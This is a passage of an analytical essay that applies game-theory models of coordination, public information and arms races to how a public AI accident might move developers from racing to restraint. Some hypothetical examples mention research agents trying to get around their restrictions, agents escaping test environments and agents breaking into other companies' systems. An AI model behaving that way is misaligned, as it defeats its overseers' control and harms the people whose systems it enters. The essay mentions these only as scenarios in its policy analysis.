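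To rule out mutual racing, an accident must also make developers take seriously the possibility that racing is the worse choice *even against a rival that races*, for instance because a developer's own systems are likely to act against it. Showing how valuable mutual restraint would be is not enough. *Monotone and Bounded Interval Equilibria in a Coordination Game with Information Aggregation*, by Shadmehr and Bernhardt, illustrates why. It studies two players, such as officers whose coup succeeds only if both join, who each get an uncertain reward if both cooperate. A player who cooperates alone always does worse than if neither had cooperated. However good the players' evidence about the reward, there is always an equilibrium in which neither ever cooperates. There are also equilibria in which players cooperate on moderately good evidence but not on very good evidence, because each fears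 that the other will hold back just when the reward looks greatest.

A sufficiently surprising accident may remove the racing equilibrium at danger levels below the 0.91 boundary, which depends on normally distributed errors. With such errors, a developer whose evidence is far worse than the public evidence attributes part of the gap to its own error, and so expects its rival to be less worried. *Crises* (Morris and Yildiz, 2019) instead assumes that shocks common to all players have *fat tails*, meaning that extreme values are much more likely than under a normal distribution, while the differences between players do not. A player that sees an enormous shock then concludes that almost all of it is common to everyone, and considers its own reading about equally likely to be higher or lower than another player's. At those odds, restraint is the better choice at any danger level above 1/2,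 and racing is no longer defensible there.

If this applies to developers, the size of the surprise matters as well as the level of danger. A danger level of 0.7 that developers reach through a series of small updates could leave both outcomes open, while the same level reached in one jump would leave only restraint. Morris and Yildiz argue that fat tails are natural when people do not know how variable the underlying process is, which seems to be the case for a new kind of AI accident. But their players learn about the shock from their own payoffs and never see its common part directly. An official report that fixed the danger at 0.7 for everyone would leave both outcomes open again, so to settle the outcome an accident has to be shocking but not exactly measured. The result is also symmetric, so a large and sudden reassurance that took the danger level below 1/2 would leave only racing.

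### How public an accident has to be

Real news is not fully common knowledge, because a rival may have missed it or may doubt that others took it in. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that even a tiny departure from common knowledge can prevent coordination in some cases.

In a version with two developers, companies A and B, the danger level is 0.4 if A has had a serious accident, which is unlikely, and −0.4 otherwise. Only A can see whether the accident has happened. If it has, A's computer automatically notifies B's computer, which confirms receipt. A's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on, until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, so the computers send about a hundred on average. The managers at each company see how many messages their own computer has sent, then decide whether to restrain or race.

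If B has received nothing, it races, since there was probably no accident. Suppose A has sent the first notice and received no confirmation. Either the notice got lost (a probability of 1%), or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (0.99 × 1% = 0.99%). The first is slightly more likely, so A thinks the chance that B knows about the accident is below 50%. At a danger level of 0.4, A needs to be more than 60% confident that B will restrain, so A races. Suppose instead that B received the notice, sent its confirmation and heard nothing more. By the same reasoning, A probably never got the confirmation, in which case A races, so B races too. The same argument applies to any number of messages. After a hundred of them, each company knows that the other knows that it knows, and so on for dozens of layers, and both still race. If the accident were common knowledge, mutual restraint would be an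 equilibrium.

At a danger level of 0.7, however, an equilibrium with restraint survives, because a developer needs only 30% confidence in its rival and believes there is almost a 50% chance that the rival received the last message. Research that Morris and Shin review finds more generally that risk-dominated equilibria are among those most sensitive to small failures of common knowledge. *Faulty Communication*, a follow-up to Rubinstein's paper, shows that his conclusion also holds when the timing of messages is more realistic, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. AI companies could therefore be left with the same doubts if they discussed an accident in a series of meetings that never included all of them.

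Common knowledge is out of reach in practice and a long chain of confirmations is not enough, so Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, provide a standard in between. An event is *common p-belief* if every player gives it a probability of at least p, is at least that confident that the others do too, and so on without end. For developers that know their own payoffs, mutual restraint is an equilibrium outcome if the danger level θ is common p-belief with p at least 1 − θ, the trust that restraint requires. At a danger level of 0.7, common 0.3-belief is enough. Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024), in *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, confirm that the endless chain matters. They show that one has to require approximate common knowledge, which is common p-belief with p close to 1, to guarantee that small differences in information lead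 to only small differences in equilibrium outcomes in every game.

Morris and Shin show that, in the model with uniform starting beliefs, private signals alone cannot meet this standard when p is above 1/2. However exact the signals are, it is never common p-belief that the danger exceeds any given level, because a developer whose signal is exactly at that level thinks its rival's signal is as likely to be lower as higher. Even many private near misses at both companies would not change this.

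A public accident supports restraint much better, even if each developer might have missed it. Suppose each has a 90% chance of noticing it, independently of the other. A developer that noticed is then 90% sure that its rival did too, and it knows that a rival that noticed is equally sure about it. The doubt stays at 10% at every layer of beliefs about the other's beliefs instead of growing. If developers that noticed restrain and the others race, the advantage of restraint over racing for a developer that noticed is θ − 0.1, compared with θ if both were sure to notice.

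The loss is larger when developers also differ in their private evidence. In the earlier example with τ = 0.5, the accident lowers the private signal a developer needs from 0.61 to 0.17, and 0.30 of that fall is the strategic effect. Now suppose the rival may have missed the accident, in which case it sticks to its old requirement of 0.61:

| Chance that the rival saw the accident | Private signal needed for restraint | Strategic effect that remains |
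|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.17 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 76% |
| 50% | 0.39 | 25% |
| 0% | 0.47 | none |

A 10% chance that the rival missed the accident removes about a quarter of the strategic effect, because the doubt also makes a rival that did see the accident more careful. Still, the effect fades gradually instead of collapsing as it does in the electronic mail game. The same numbers apply if the rival certainly saw the news but may have dismissed it as irrelevant to its own systems.

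### Public evidence that developers create themselves

Besides the accident itself, developers watch whether rivals postpone releases, how share prices move and how governments respond. These are public signals too, but their precision depends on what the developers themselves know and do.

*Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2004) models this with a financial market. Investors first trade an asset, using their private evidence about the strength of a regime such as a currency peg, and then decide whether to attack the regime. The asset's price is public and combines what the investors know, with some noise. The better their private evidence, the more strongly they trade on it, and the more precise the price becomes as a public signal. Angeletos and Werning find that when private evidence is good enough, multiple equilibria are certain to return. They find the same in a second version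 without a market, where players see a noisy public signal of what others are doing. Their real-world case is the Argentine crisis of 2001–2002, when bank deposits and the peso's forward rate worsened steadily for months while people making crucial economic decisions watched closely.

This reverses the earlier result that almost exact private evidence makes an accident nearly irrelevant. That result held τ fixed while σ shrank. If public evidence is instead always as precise as private evidence, so that τ = σ, then γ = 2/(3σ²), and the outcome is sure to be unique only if σ is at least 0.33. Better evidence now makes it more likely that both outcomes are possible. Laboratories that understand their systems well might therefore depend more on focal points, if their behaviour reveals to everyone what they know.

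Information about rivals does not have to be public to have this effect. In *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (Kuhle and Grafenhofer, 2019), players receive noisy private information about each other's actions as well as about the payoffs. The game has multiple equilibria when the information about actions is precise, but only one when it is poor. By this logic, inspections or espionage that let developers see what a rival is doing could make mutual restraint possible at danger levels where it would otherwise be impossible, though they would not by themselves make developers choose it.

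Official responses are a special case because the responding body may know more than the developers. *Self-Fulfilling Crises and Central Bank Communication* (Galvão and Shalders, 2019) describes a finding from Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan's *Coordination and Policy Traps* that a policy intervention that conveys information about the underlying situation also lets private players coordinate on it, which may bring back multiple equilibria. Suppose a government orders emergency inspections after an accident. Developers may infer that the government has alarming classified evidence or that it is acting for show, and each must also guess which inference its rival will draw. A strong response could therefore leave the outcome more open than the accident did.

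### What to announce, and when

If a public body that investigates accidents worries that developers will settle on the worst equilibrium available, publishing everything it knows may be a mistake. Galvão and Shalders study a central bank that wants to defend a currency peg and assumes that speculators will settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the bank. Its best policy is to reveal only whether the economy is in a low or a high region of possible states. The high region combines states in which an attack could succeed with states in which an attack would be unprofitable regardless of what other speculators do. If the bank draws the line between the regions in the right place, no speculator attacks when it announces the high region. If it revealed the exact state, speculators would attack in every state where an attack could be profitable.

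The same reasoning applies to the race. If an investigator announces that the danger level is exactly 0.8, both outcomes remain possible. But suppose it announces only that the level is above 0.6, which leaves levels above 1 possible. If developers also have fairly exact private signals, the chain of reasoning can start at those higher levels and continue down to 0.6, leaving restraint as the only outcome. The investigator has to commit to this form of announcement before it knows the result. In Galvão and Shalders's model, a central bank that cannot commit may be forced to reveal everything, because speculators assume the worst about whatever it withholds.

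Timing can help as well. Basak and Zhou (2025), in *Panics and Early Warnings*, design a warning that works even if players would otherwise settle on the worst outcome. The paper is about bank runs and similar panics. In the AI version described here, racing replaces joining the run. Each of two developers can race immediately by taking an irreversible step, such as starting a large training run, or wait and choose again in a second period. In a good state, restraint pays off whatever the rival does. In a medium state, it pays off only if the rival restrains too. In a bad state, it fails whatever the rival does. Racing immediately is worth 1. Restraining in both periods is worth 2 if restraint pays off and 0 if it fails. Waiting and then racing is worth 1, or 1 − c if restraint has failed, where c is a small penalty for the delay.

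If an agency announces before the first period that the state is medium, both developers may still race right away because each expects the other to. The same can happen if the agency announces that the state is "not bad" and the medium state is at least as likely as the good one. Basak and Zhou's agency instead promises to announce, just before the second period, whether restraint can still succeed. It raises an alert if the state is bad, or if the state is medium and a developer has already raced.

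A developer would never wait and then race regardless of the announcement, since it could do better by racing at once. So any developer that waits will race if there is an alert and restrain if there is none. The worst case for waiting is a rival that is certain to race. Racing at once then gives the developer 1. If it waits, it gets 2 when the state is good, which has probability g, because there is no alert. Otherwise there is an alert and it gets 1 − c. Waiting is therefore better if 2g + (1 − c)(1 − g) > 1, or c < g/(1 − g). With a 10% chance of a good state, the delay cost c must be below about 0.11. When this condition holds, both developers wait, and both restrain unless the state is bad and an alert comes. Waiting and then following the announcement is the only pair of strategies that survives the deletion of dominated choices.

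The result holds only if each developer thinks restraint might succeed whatever the rival does, and might also fail whatever the rival does. If the agency announced early that the state was not bad, it would remove some of this doubt, and the panic could return. An accident that left everyone certain of a medium state would have the same effect. The agency must also be able to see whether a developer has taken the irreversible step, and must report soon enough that developers lose little by waiting. These conditions are more likely to hold at the start of a training run than when both developers are already racing at full speed.

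Basak and Zhou's agency commits to its announcement in advance. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2024), in *Informational Puts*, find a policy that a public body would want to carry out without committing in advance. The body stays silent as long as players choose the action it prefers. If they begin to lose confidence, it releases public information that is inconclusive but can restore that confidence. In their model, this policy makes the best equilibrium the only one. After an accident, an agency could hold back some of its evidence and release it only if developers' restraint began to weaken, an option it would lose by publishing everything at once.

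## Whether developers give a public accident too much weight

Developers respond more strongly to a public accident than its evidence alone would lead them to, because each expects the others to respond too. The same is true when the evidence is misleading, as when an accident exaggerates the danger, understates it, or mostly concerns a different one. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, worked out when players who respond rationally to such a signal end up further from the truth than they would have been without it.

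### Matching the danger and matching the rival

In their model, players choose an amount instead of one of two actions. Applied to the race, each developer chooses how much to restrain, and the amount that fits the danger is θ itself. A developer loses more the further its choice a is from θ, and also the further it is from what the others choose. The second concern has a weight r between 0 and 1, so the developer's best choice is

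a = (1 − r) × (its estimate of θ) + r × (its estimate of the others' average choice).

This game always has a single equilibrium, however precise the public evidence is. Let α be the precision of the public signal y, and β the precision of each developer's private signal x. A developer's best estimate of θ is m = (αy + βx)/(α + β), and m is also its best guess of any other developer's private signal. If the others give a weight k to their private signals and 1 − k to y, the developer expects them to choose km + (1 − k)y on average. Put this into the best choice above, require the developer to use the same k as everyone else, and the result is

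a = (αy + β(1 − r)x)/(α + β(1 − r)).

Morris and Shin assume a very large number of players, but the formula is the same for two developers who each want to match both θ and the other developer. If r = 0, each signal gets the weight its accuracy warrants. If r is greater than 0, developers treat their private evidence as if it were less precise than it is.

In the earlier example with σ = 0.3 and τ = 0.5, α is 4 and β is about 11.1, so accuracy alone warrants a weight of 26% on the public signal. With r = 3/4, developers give it 59%. A developer with a private signal of 0.4 that sees an accident with y = 0.8 estimates the danger at 0.51 but chooses a restraint of 0.64, because it expects the others to estimate the danger at 0.58 on average and to believe that the average estimate is 0.64. Each further layer of expectations is closer to 0.8.

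### When better public evidence makes things worse

Morris and Shin measure the cost of this by the average squared distance between the players' choices and θ. They leave out the players' losses from failing to match each other, because in their model these add up to zero: a player who guesses the others' choices better than average gains exactly what the rest lose. Each choice misses θ by a weighted average of the public and private errors, so the expected squared error is

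(α + β(1 − r)²)/(α + β(1 − r))².

Differentiating with respect to α shows that a more precise public signal increases the error when

α < (2r − 1)(1 − r)β.

This can happen only if r is above 1/2. With r = 3/4, it happens as long as the public signal is less than an eighth as precise as a private one:

| Precision of public signal relative to private | Weight that accuracy warrants | Weight that players give it | Expected squared error (1 = no public signal) |
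|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 11% | 33% | 1.33 |
| 0.36 (the example above) | 26% | 59% | 1.14 |
| 1/2 | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 67% | 89% | 0.41 |

In the first row, the public signal has eight times the variance of a private one and gets a third of the weight, so the squared error is (1/3)² × 8 + (2/3)² × 1 = 1.33. If players weighted the signals by accuracy, the public signal would help, reducing the error from 1 with the private signal alone to 0.89.

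The table also leaves out a drawback. Morris and Shin point out that players who rely less on private information have less reason to pay for it. A developer that expects to follow the public record anyway gains less from its own expensive safety tests.

Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the result supports openness at central banks, though many readers had taken it as an argument against openness. The product (2r − 1)(1 − r) is at most 1/8, at r = 3/4, so public information must have at least eight times the variance of private information before making it more precise does harm. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on economic data than any trader does. He also showed that having the public signal is better than having none whenever α > (2r − 1)β, which is always true if the two kinds of signal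 are equally precise.

His formulas apply to AI developers too, but his argument about who is better informed may not. A developer has the logs and test results of its own systems, while the public may have only a few visible accidents to go on. With σ = 0.3, public evidence is less than an eighth as precise as private evidence once τ exceeds 0.85, which seems plausible for a single accident. But τ has to cover all public evidence, including published evaluations and earlier incidents, so a new accident usually adds to evidence that may already be precise enough to be past the harmful range.

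Morris and Shin's web appendix has a two-player version of their model in which θ is either 0 or 1 and each signal is either right or wrong. Better public information can do harm there only if private signals are right at least 97% of the time, so developers would have to be very sure of their own evidence for this to matter. If private signals are right 99% of the time and r = 3/4, the formula in the appendix implies that improving the public signal increases the error until that signal is right about 91% of the time.

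Morris, Shin and Tong (2006), in a reply under the same title, accepted Svensson's conclusions but noted that the hurdle (2r − 1)β approaches β as r approaches 1. They also questioned the assumption that the errors in different signals are independent, which fails when everyone shares a flawed conventional wisdom. In their example, two players with r = 1/2 have private signals that all contain the same hidden error. A central bank can publish its best estimate, which also contains some of that error, or a less precise signal that is free of it. For one set of values, the best estimate is as precise as a private signal and twice as precise as the alternative, yet publishing it leaves an expected squared error of 0.39, compared with 0.35 for the alternative. With values Svensson considered more sensible, the best estimate does much better, leaving an error of 0.20.

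Shared errors seem likely in AI safety. If all the leading developers rely on the same kind of test, and investigators also use it to judge how serious an accident was, the investigators' report will repeat the developers' mistake and make everyone more confident in it.

Two later papers give more reason to take the harm seriously. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, add a policymaker who acts on the economy as well as making announcements, and find that this considerably strengthens Morris and Shin's conclusion. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) studies players who care mostly about matching their neighbours in a network, and finds that noisy public information does harm when a small, dense core of players relies on it too heavily. A few leading AI companies that watch each other closely could form such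 a core.

### Whether matching is worth anything to the developers as a group

The analysis so far assumes that the group gains nothing when a developer matches its rivals. Angeletos and Pavan (2006), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, drop that assumption. They compare r with the weight on others' choices, written r* here, that would be best for the players as a group if they could agree in advance how to use their evidence but could not share it. In Morris and Shin's model r* is 0, so any r above 0 is too much.

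More precise public evidence reduces the total error in players' estimates and makes more of the remaining error common to them all, so they differ less from each other but are more often wrong together. If players would choose what is best for the group when they knew θ exactly, Angeletos and Pavan find that the reduction in total error always helps. The shift towards common errors also helps if r is positive and no larger than r*, but it can do harm if r is larger than r*. Better public evidence can therefore make the group worse off only in the second case, where players care more about matching each other than is good for the group.

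One of their examples resembles a race in which restraint works better when it is shared. Investors earn a higher return when others invest more, and each investor ignores the benefit that its own investment brings to the others. Replace investment with restraint, and let K be the average restraint. A developer that restrains by k gets

((1 − r)θ + rK)k − k²/2.

Its best choice is (1 − r)θ + rK, the same rule as in Morris and Shin's model, but now r* = 2r. With r = 1/4 and the precisions from before, the weights on the public accident are:

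| | Weight on the accident |
|---|---|
| Warranted by accuracy alone | 26% |
| Given by developers | 32% |
| Best for developers as a group | 42% |

Here developers give the accident more weight than its accuracy warrants, but less than would be best for them as a group. They also restrain too little in general. Even if they knew θ exactly, each would choose θ, although 1.5θ would be best for them all. Angeletos and Pavan show that more precise public information always helps in this model, and they describe a payment that corrects both mistakes. In the AI version, a regulator would pay developers r × K for each unit of restraint, so that restraint earned more when others restrained too. The regulator would recover the money by charging everyone the same fixed amount.

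A real race probably combines both models, since developers can want to match each other for different reasons. If two companies slow down together and the extra time lets them fix a weakness they share, each benefits from the other's restraint and r* is high. If a company slows down only as much as its rival does, to keep its place in the market, any rank it gains comes at the rival's expense, as in Morris and Shin's model. Developers who mainly fear a shared catastrophe could therefore give an accident too little weight, while developers who mainly fear falling behind could give the same accident too much.

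Even when r* is high, sharing more information may not be better if the outcome depends on who hears from whom. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) finds that a network connecting everyone can leave users worse off than another network would, even though the paper's welfare measure fully counts the losses from failing to coordinate.

These models also leave out everyone except the players. Morris and Shin's appendix gives an example where society benefits only if the average action reaches a certain level. Suppose the public needs a restraint of at least 0.6, the true danger level is 0.5, and developers restrain by exactly as much as the public signal indicates. If the signal is precise, with τ = 0.1, they reach 0.6 only 16% of the time. With τ = 0.5 they reach it 42% of the time, because a large error can push them to more restraint than the true danger level would. If the true danger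 level is 0.7, however, the noisier signal lowers their chance from 84% to 58%. Someone who wants more restraint than the developers do might therefore welcome an accident that exaggerates the danger, but would do better with accurate evidence if the danger were great enough.

### A dramatic accident and a quiet finding

Suppose the main danger in the race is that developers lose control of AI agents that do research. A self-driving car then kills a pedestrian, and the crash leads the news for weeks. The crash is weak evidence about the main danger, though it may show how readily companies release systems they do not fully understand. In the same month, an outside laboratory publishes a technical report on how often research agents from several companies try to get around their restrictions. Nobody has been hurt, and few people read the report. Let the error τ be 1 for the crash and 0.2 for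 the report.

This example keeps σ = 0.3 and r = 3/4 and assumes for now that matching has no value to the group. If every developer sees the crash, they give it a weight of 26%, although its accuracy warrants only 8%. If the true danger level is 0.3 but the crash makes it look like 1, their average restraint is 0.49, compared with 0.36 if they weighted the crash correctly. A reassuring event can cause an equally large error in the other direction. If the true danger level is 0.8 and developers see an accident that staff contained easily, with y = 0.1 and the same τ, average restraint falls to 0.61.

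Every developer in this calculation knows that the crash is weak evidence, and they would ignore it if it carried no evidence at all, unless multiple equilibria made it a focal point. Misjudging its relevance would add a second error. Developers who thought the crash was as informative as the laboratory's report would give it a weight of 90% and restrain by 0.93 on average when the true danger level was 0.3.

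If all developers knew of the report, they would give it 90% of the weight, which is still more than the 69% it deserves. But the report is so precise that the expected squared error would fall from 0.090 to 0.033. The crash raises the error from 0.090 to 0.119. The crash gets more news coverage, but developers would be better off if everyone read the report and nobody heard about the crash.

Research on AI incident databases suggests that publicity often works this way. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a harm enters a public database only if someone recognises it as an AI failure and reports it, and the report is then picked up and falls within the database's scope. Sudden, dramatic and novel harms to individual English-speaking consumers, such as a fatal collision or a shocking chatbot output that goes viral, are among the most likely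 to be included. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that harms which build up slowly, such as dependency, rarely produce a single reportable event.

Developers could correct for this bias if they knew its size, but the incident databases do not show it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that such data usually reflect how people report incidents more than what happens, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that databases that rely on media coverage miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. These works mostly concern harms to users and the public, not a loss of control over advanced systems. They are good evidence about which events become visible, but they do not measure how far those events misrepresent the danger that matters in a race between developers.

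A misleading accident can also lead developers to respond to the wrong danger. After the crash, two developers might both slow their work on cars but continue at full speed with research agents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as open questions how to make the long-term response to an acute risk cover the whole range of risks, and whether controlled scenarios could serve as convincing warnings. A good demonstration could bring the laboratory's finding the attention that the crash gets automatically, though rivals may doubt a demonstration by anyone who would benefit from their restraint.

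### Telling only some of the developers

Cornand and Heinemann (2008), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, object that Morris and Shin consider only how precise a public signal should be and assume that everyone receives it. In their version, a share P of the players sees the public signal, and the rest have only their private evidence. A player that sees the signal gives it a weight of

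α/(α + β(1 − rP)).

When P is small, this is close to what accuracy warrants, because a player who expects few others to have seen the signal has little reason to use it for predicting them. The group does best when the share that sees it is

P = (α + β)/(3rβ),

or when everyone does, if the formula gives more than 1. An authority that can choose this share should always release the signal as precisely as it can, and should release it to everyone once it is at least twice as precise as private evidence. For the two events above, the expected squared error is:

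| Share of developers who see it | Crash (τ = 1) | Laboratory's report (τ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 10% | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| 50% | 0.087 | 0.059 |
| All | 0.119 | 0.033 |

Telling 48% of developers about the crash works best, though it is only very slightly better than telling none. The laboratory's report should go to every developer, and most of its value is lost if only a tenth of them read it.

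Cornand and Heinemann suggest that central banks can limit how many people receive information by giving speeches without publishing them, briefing a few journalists, or releasing information at irregular times. These methods would not contain news of a fatal crash, but they might work for an investigator's early and uncertain findings, though those could still leak. In Cornand and Heinemann's model, no player who has the signal wants to pass it on to everyone, because the player would lose an advantage in predicting what the others will do. In a race, by contrast, a developer would want its rival to hear alarming findings, but the rival might doubt them, as it might doubt a report of a near miss.

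A more basic objection to partial publicity in a race is that it prevents overreaction by making developers unsure what their rivals have seen, when mutual restraint depends on knowing that rivals saw the accident too. In the yes-or-no model, a 10% chance that the rival had missed an accident removed about a quarter of the strategic effect. If shared restraint is valuable in itself, as in the investment example, this doubt makes the group worse off, and everyone should hear the findings.

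An authority can also choose how clearly to speak. Myatt and Wallace distinguish the *quality* of a signal, which is how accurate its source is, from its *clarity*, which is how similarly different people understand it. In their model of an economy, a central bank should always share some information, but never with perfect clarity. Some vagueness makes its announcement about as public as people's other sources and keeps prices closer to what people expect.

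*Socially Optimal Coordination* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2006) supports the opposite conclusion for a race in which matching is valuable. It compares a detailed message, which carries more information but which people interpret differently, with a simple one that everybody understands alike. If r* is at least as large as r, a policymaker may well prefer the simple message. After an accident, a one-sentence statement that agents of a certain capability can escape standard test environments might then do more for mutual restraint than hundreds of pages of logs that each company's engineers would interpret differently.

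## What formal models of arms races and AI races imply

Few models of arms races or AI races include accidents, but most include a parameter that an accident could change, such as the probability of a disaster, the harm it would do, or how much each side dislikes racing. By changing that parameter for every player at once, and assuming they all know it has changed, we can work out whether a public rise in perceived danger would make them act differently.

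### Arms races driven by fear

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study two countries that decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming but not the other's, and the two costs are independent. In terms of the AI race, a developer that races pays its own cost c, and it gains μ if its rival restrains. A developer that restrains while its rival races loses d, which is larger than μ. So a developer races if

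c < μ + (d − μ)w,

where w is the probability that the rival races.

Suppose μ = 0.05, d = 1, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. Only 6% of possible developers have a cost below 0.05 and race whatever the rival does. But a 6% chance of facing one of them makes racing worthwhile for any developer with a cost below 0.10, which is 11% of them. An 11% chance makes racing worthwhile for 18%, and so on until every developer races, although almost all of them would prefer mutual restraint. Baliga and Sjöström show that every developer races whenever the share of developers with a cost below c is at least c/d for every possible c.

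An accident can stop the spiral if it raises what racing costs each developer. Add the same publicly known amount to every possible cost:

| Rise in cost | New range of costs | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 to 0.90 | both race |
| 0.07 | 0.07 to 0.97 | both race, or both restrain |
| 0.15 | 0.15 to 1.05 | both restrain |

After a rise of 0.07, no developer wants to race against a restrained rival, but all still want to race against a rival that races. After a rise of 0.15, 6% of developers would restrain whatever the rival did, and the spiral leads to restraint instead of racing. The change is abrupt because developers' costs are fairly similar. If the costs varied more, the share of developers who race would fall gradually.

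The accident has to raise c, the loss a developer suffers from its own racing, for instance by showing that a company's most advanced agents are likely to attack the company's own systems. A disaster that would hit both developers no matter which one caused it does not enter c in this way.

Baliga and Sjöström also let the two sides talk before they choose. Each side has a motive to mislead the other, as with reports of near misses, yet talk can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero if very few players would race against a restrained rival. In the equilibrium that achieves this, players with very low costs and players with high costs both send a conciliatory message, while those in between send an aggressive one. Two aggressive messages lead to mutual restraint, and one of each leads to a race. After two conciliatory messages, only the players with very low costs race. Because the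 players in between have sent a different message, fear no longer spreads through them to the high-cost players, who can then trust a conciliatory rival. Talks after an accident might therefore lead developers to restraint even if the accident had raised their costs too little to stop the spiral.

### Public events that tip rivals towards racing

In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström add a third party who wants one side to be aggressive. The third party knows how reluctant that side is to act that way, and can only send a public message. Their examples include Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada.

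In an example with two developers, A and B, μ = 0.2, d = 0.6 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without the third party, each races with a probability of 33%. The third party is a provocateur, such as an investor or official close to A, who wants A to race. The provocateur gains from provoking only when A's cost is between 0.34 and 0.44, because A would then restrain if left alone but race if it feared B. B hears the provocation, infers that A is about to race, and races with a probability of 60%. That justifies A's fear, so A races too.

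Silence also makes B more likely to race, from 33% to 35%, because B infers that A isn't one of the developers who restrain unless provoked. Overall, A's probability of racing rises from 33% to 44%, and both developers are worse off, even though neither has learned anything about the danger of the technology.

A third party who wants peace has no such influence when the actions are strategic complements. It would send a calming message whatever A's cost was, so both sides learn nothing from the message and ignore it. By the same logic, a campaigner known to want restraint could not change the race with words alone, whereas an accident might, because it provides evidence. But someone who wants a developer to race can also use the accident, by presenting it as proof of how far the rival has got.

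Some accidents by themselves show rivals how capable an AI system is as well as how dangerous, as when one company's agents break into another company's computers. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models the effects of information about capability. Each state in the model divides its effort between making a new technology safe and making it perform well, and states may know no one's capability, only their own, or everyone's. When states learn a rival's capability, those that find they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close cut corners on safety to get ahead.

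Which effect is stronger depends on how *decisive* the race is, that is, how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had earlier found, in a model, that rivals take more risk when they know each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute that result to the model's assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. In less decisive races, public knowledge of capabilities often makes everyone safer. An accident that revealed two developers to be almost equally capable could therefore speed up a highly decisive race even as it raised their estimates of the danger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile or not very capable leaves a risky technology unused unless it catches up with the leader. News that it had caught up would be bad for safety there too.

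### When the cost of a shared disaster cancels out

In the models so far, each side has its own reasons for racing or restraint. In two models of the race to AGI (AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks), both sides instead fear the same disaster. These two models seem to lead to opposite conclusions about whether that fear can restrain either side.

RAND has two countries choose between a baseline path and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. Equal choices give each a 50% chance of being first, and a country that restrains alone has a smaller chance, x. If at least one of them accelerates, both pay a disaster cost K. Racing against a restrained rival then gains

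G = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

in expected prizes and costs K. If G is larger than K, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Once K exceeds G, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual racing.

These payoffs fit the earlier notation neatly. The cost of lone restraint turns out to equal K, and the danger level is θ = 1 − G/K. If the prizes are 100 and 20 and x is 25%, G is 20, and a rising disaster cost has this effect:

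| Disaster cost K | Danger level θ | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | both race |
| 25 | 0.2 | both race, or both restrain |
| 40 | 0.5 | both race, or both restrain |
| 80 | 0.75 | both race, or both restrain |

θ stays below 1 however large K becomes, and everyone knows this. An accident that only raises K therefore cannot rule out mutual racing, for the same reason as in the basic LessWrong model. It can make mutual restraint possible, and past K = 40 it makes restraint risk-dominant.

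Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a larger disaster would not slow the race at all. In his model, whichever of two players deploys AGI first pays an investment cost I. With probability q, the system is misaligned and both players suffer a loss D. Otherwise, in the simplest version, the first player takes the whole value V. Its expected payoff is

(1 − q)V − qD − I,

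and the player that comes second expects −qD. A player deploys as soon as coming first is better than coming second. The disaster term is the same on both sides of this comparison and drops out, leaving

V > I/(1 − q).

When q = 20% and I = 1, a player deploys once V exceeds 1.25, whether D is 10 or 100. But it expects to gain from deploying only once V reaches 3.75 when D is 10, or 26.25 when D is 100. In the range between the two thresholds, which Tan calls the "suicide region", players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The region grows with D. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until V reached 6.25 when D is 10, or 51.25 when D is 100.

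Tan applies this to warning shots, which are limited disasters such as a trading agent crashing the financial markets or a system cutting power to hospitals. A warning shot may persuade players that D is larger than they thought, but D doesn't affect when they deploy if they think the risk is the same whoever deploys. If each player instead believes that its own safety work is better than its rival's, a warning shot speeds up the race. Suppose a player puts the risk at 20% if it deploys and 25% if its rival does. By its own estimate, deploying first now also reduces the chance of disaster. This lowers the player's threshold from 1.25 to 0.63 when D = 10, and to 0 when D = 20, so the more the accident raises a player's estimate of D, the sooner that player deploys.

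On this account, an accident helps only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. They could require developers to post a deposit and forfeit it if they deploy an uncertified system. The deposit would have to be 2D to bring the race back to the planner's threshold. Tan concedes that nobody could pay this if D is a global catastrophe, but smaller deposits would still help. Governments could also guarantee the loser a share of the prize, which would have to be 40% if q = 20%, I = 1 and D = 10.

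Tan's algebra is right for the comparison he makes, but in that comparison the alternative to deploying is *always* that the rival deploys. There is no outcome in which neither does. Suppose that a player who waits gives a probability p to the rival also holding back, in which case both get 0. Waiting is then worth −(1 − p)qD, and deploying is better only if

(1 − q)V > I + pqD.

The disaster cost counts in proportion to trust:

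| Trust in the rival (p) | Value V that triggers deployment, D = 10 | Value V that triggers deployment, D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 13.75 |
| 100% | 3.75 | 26.25 |

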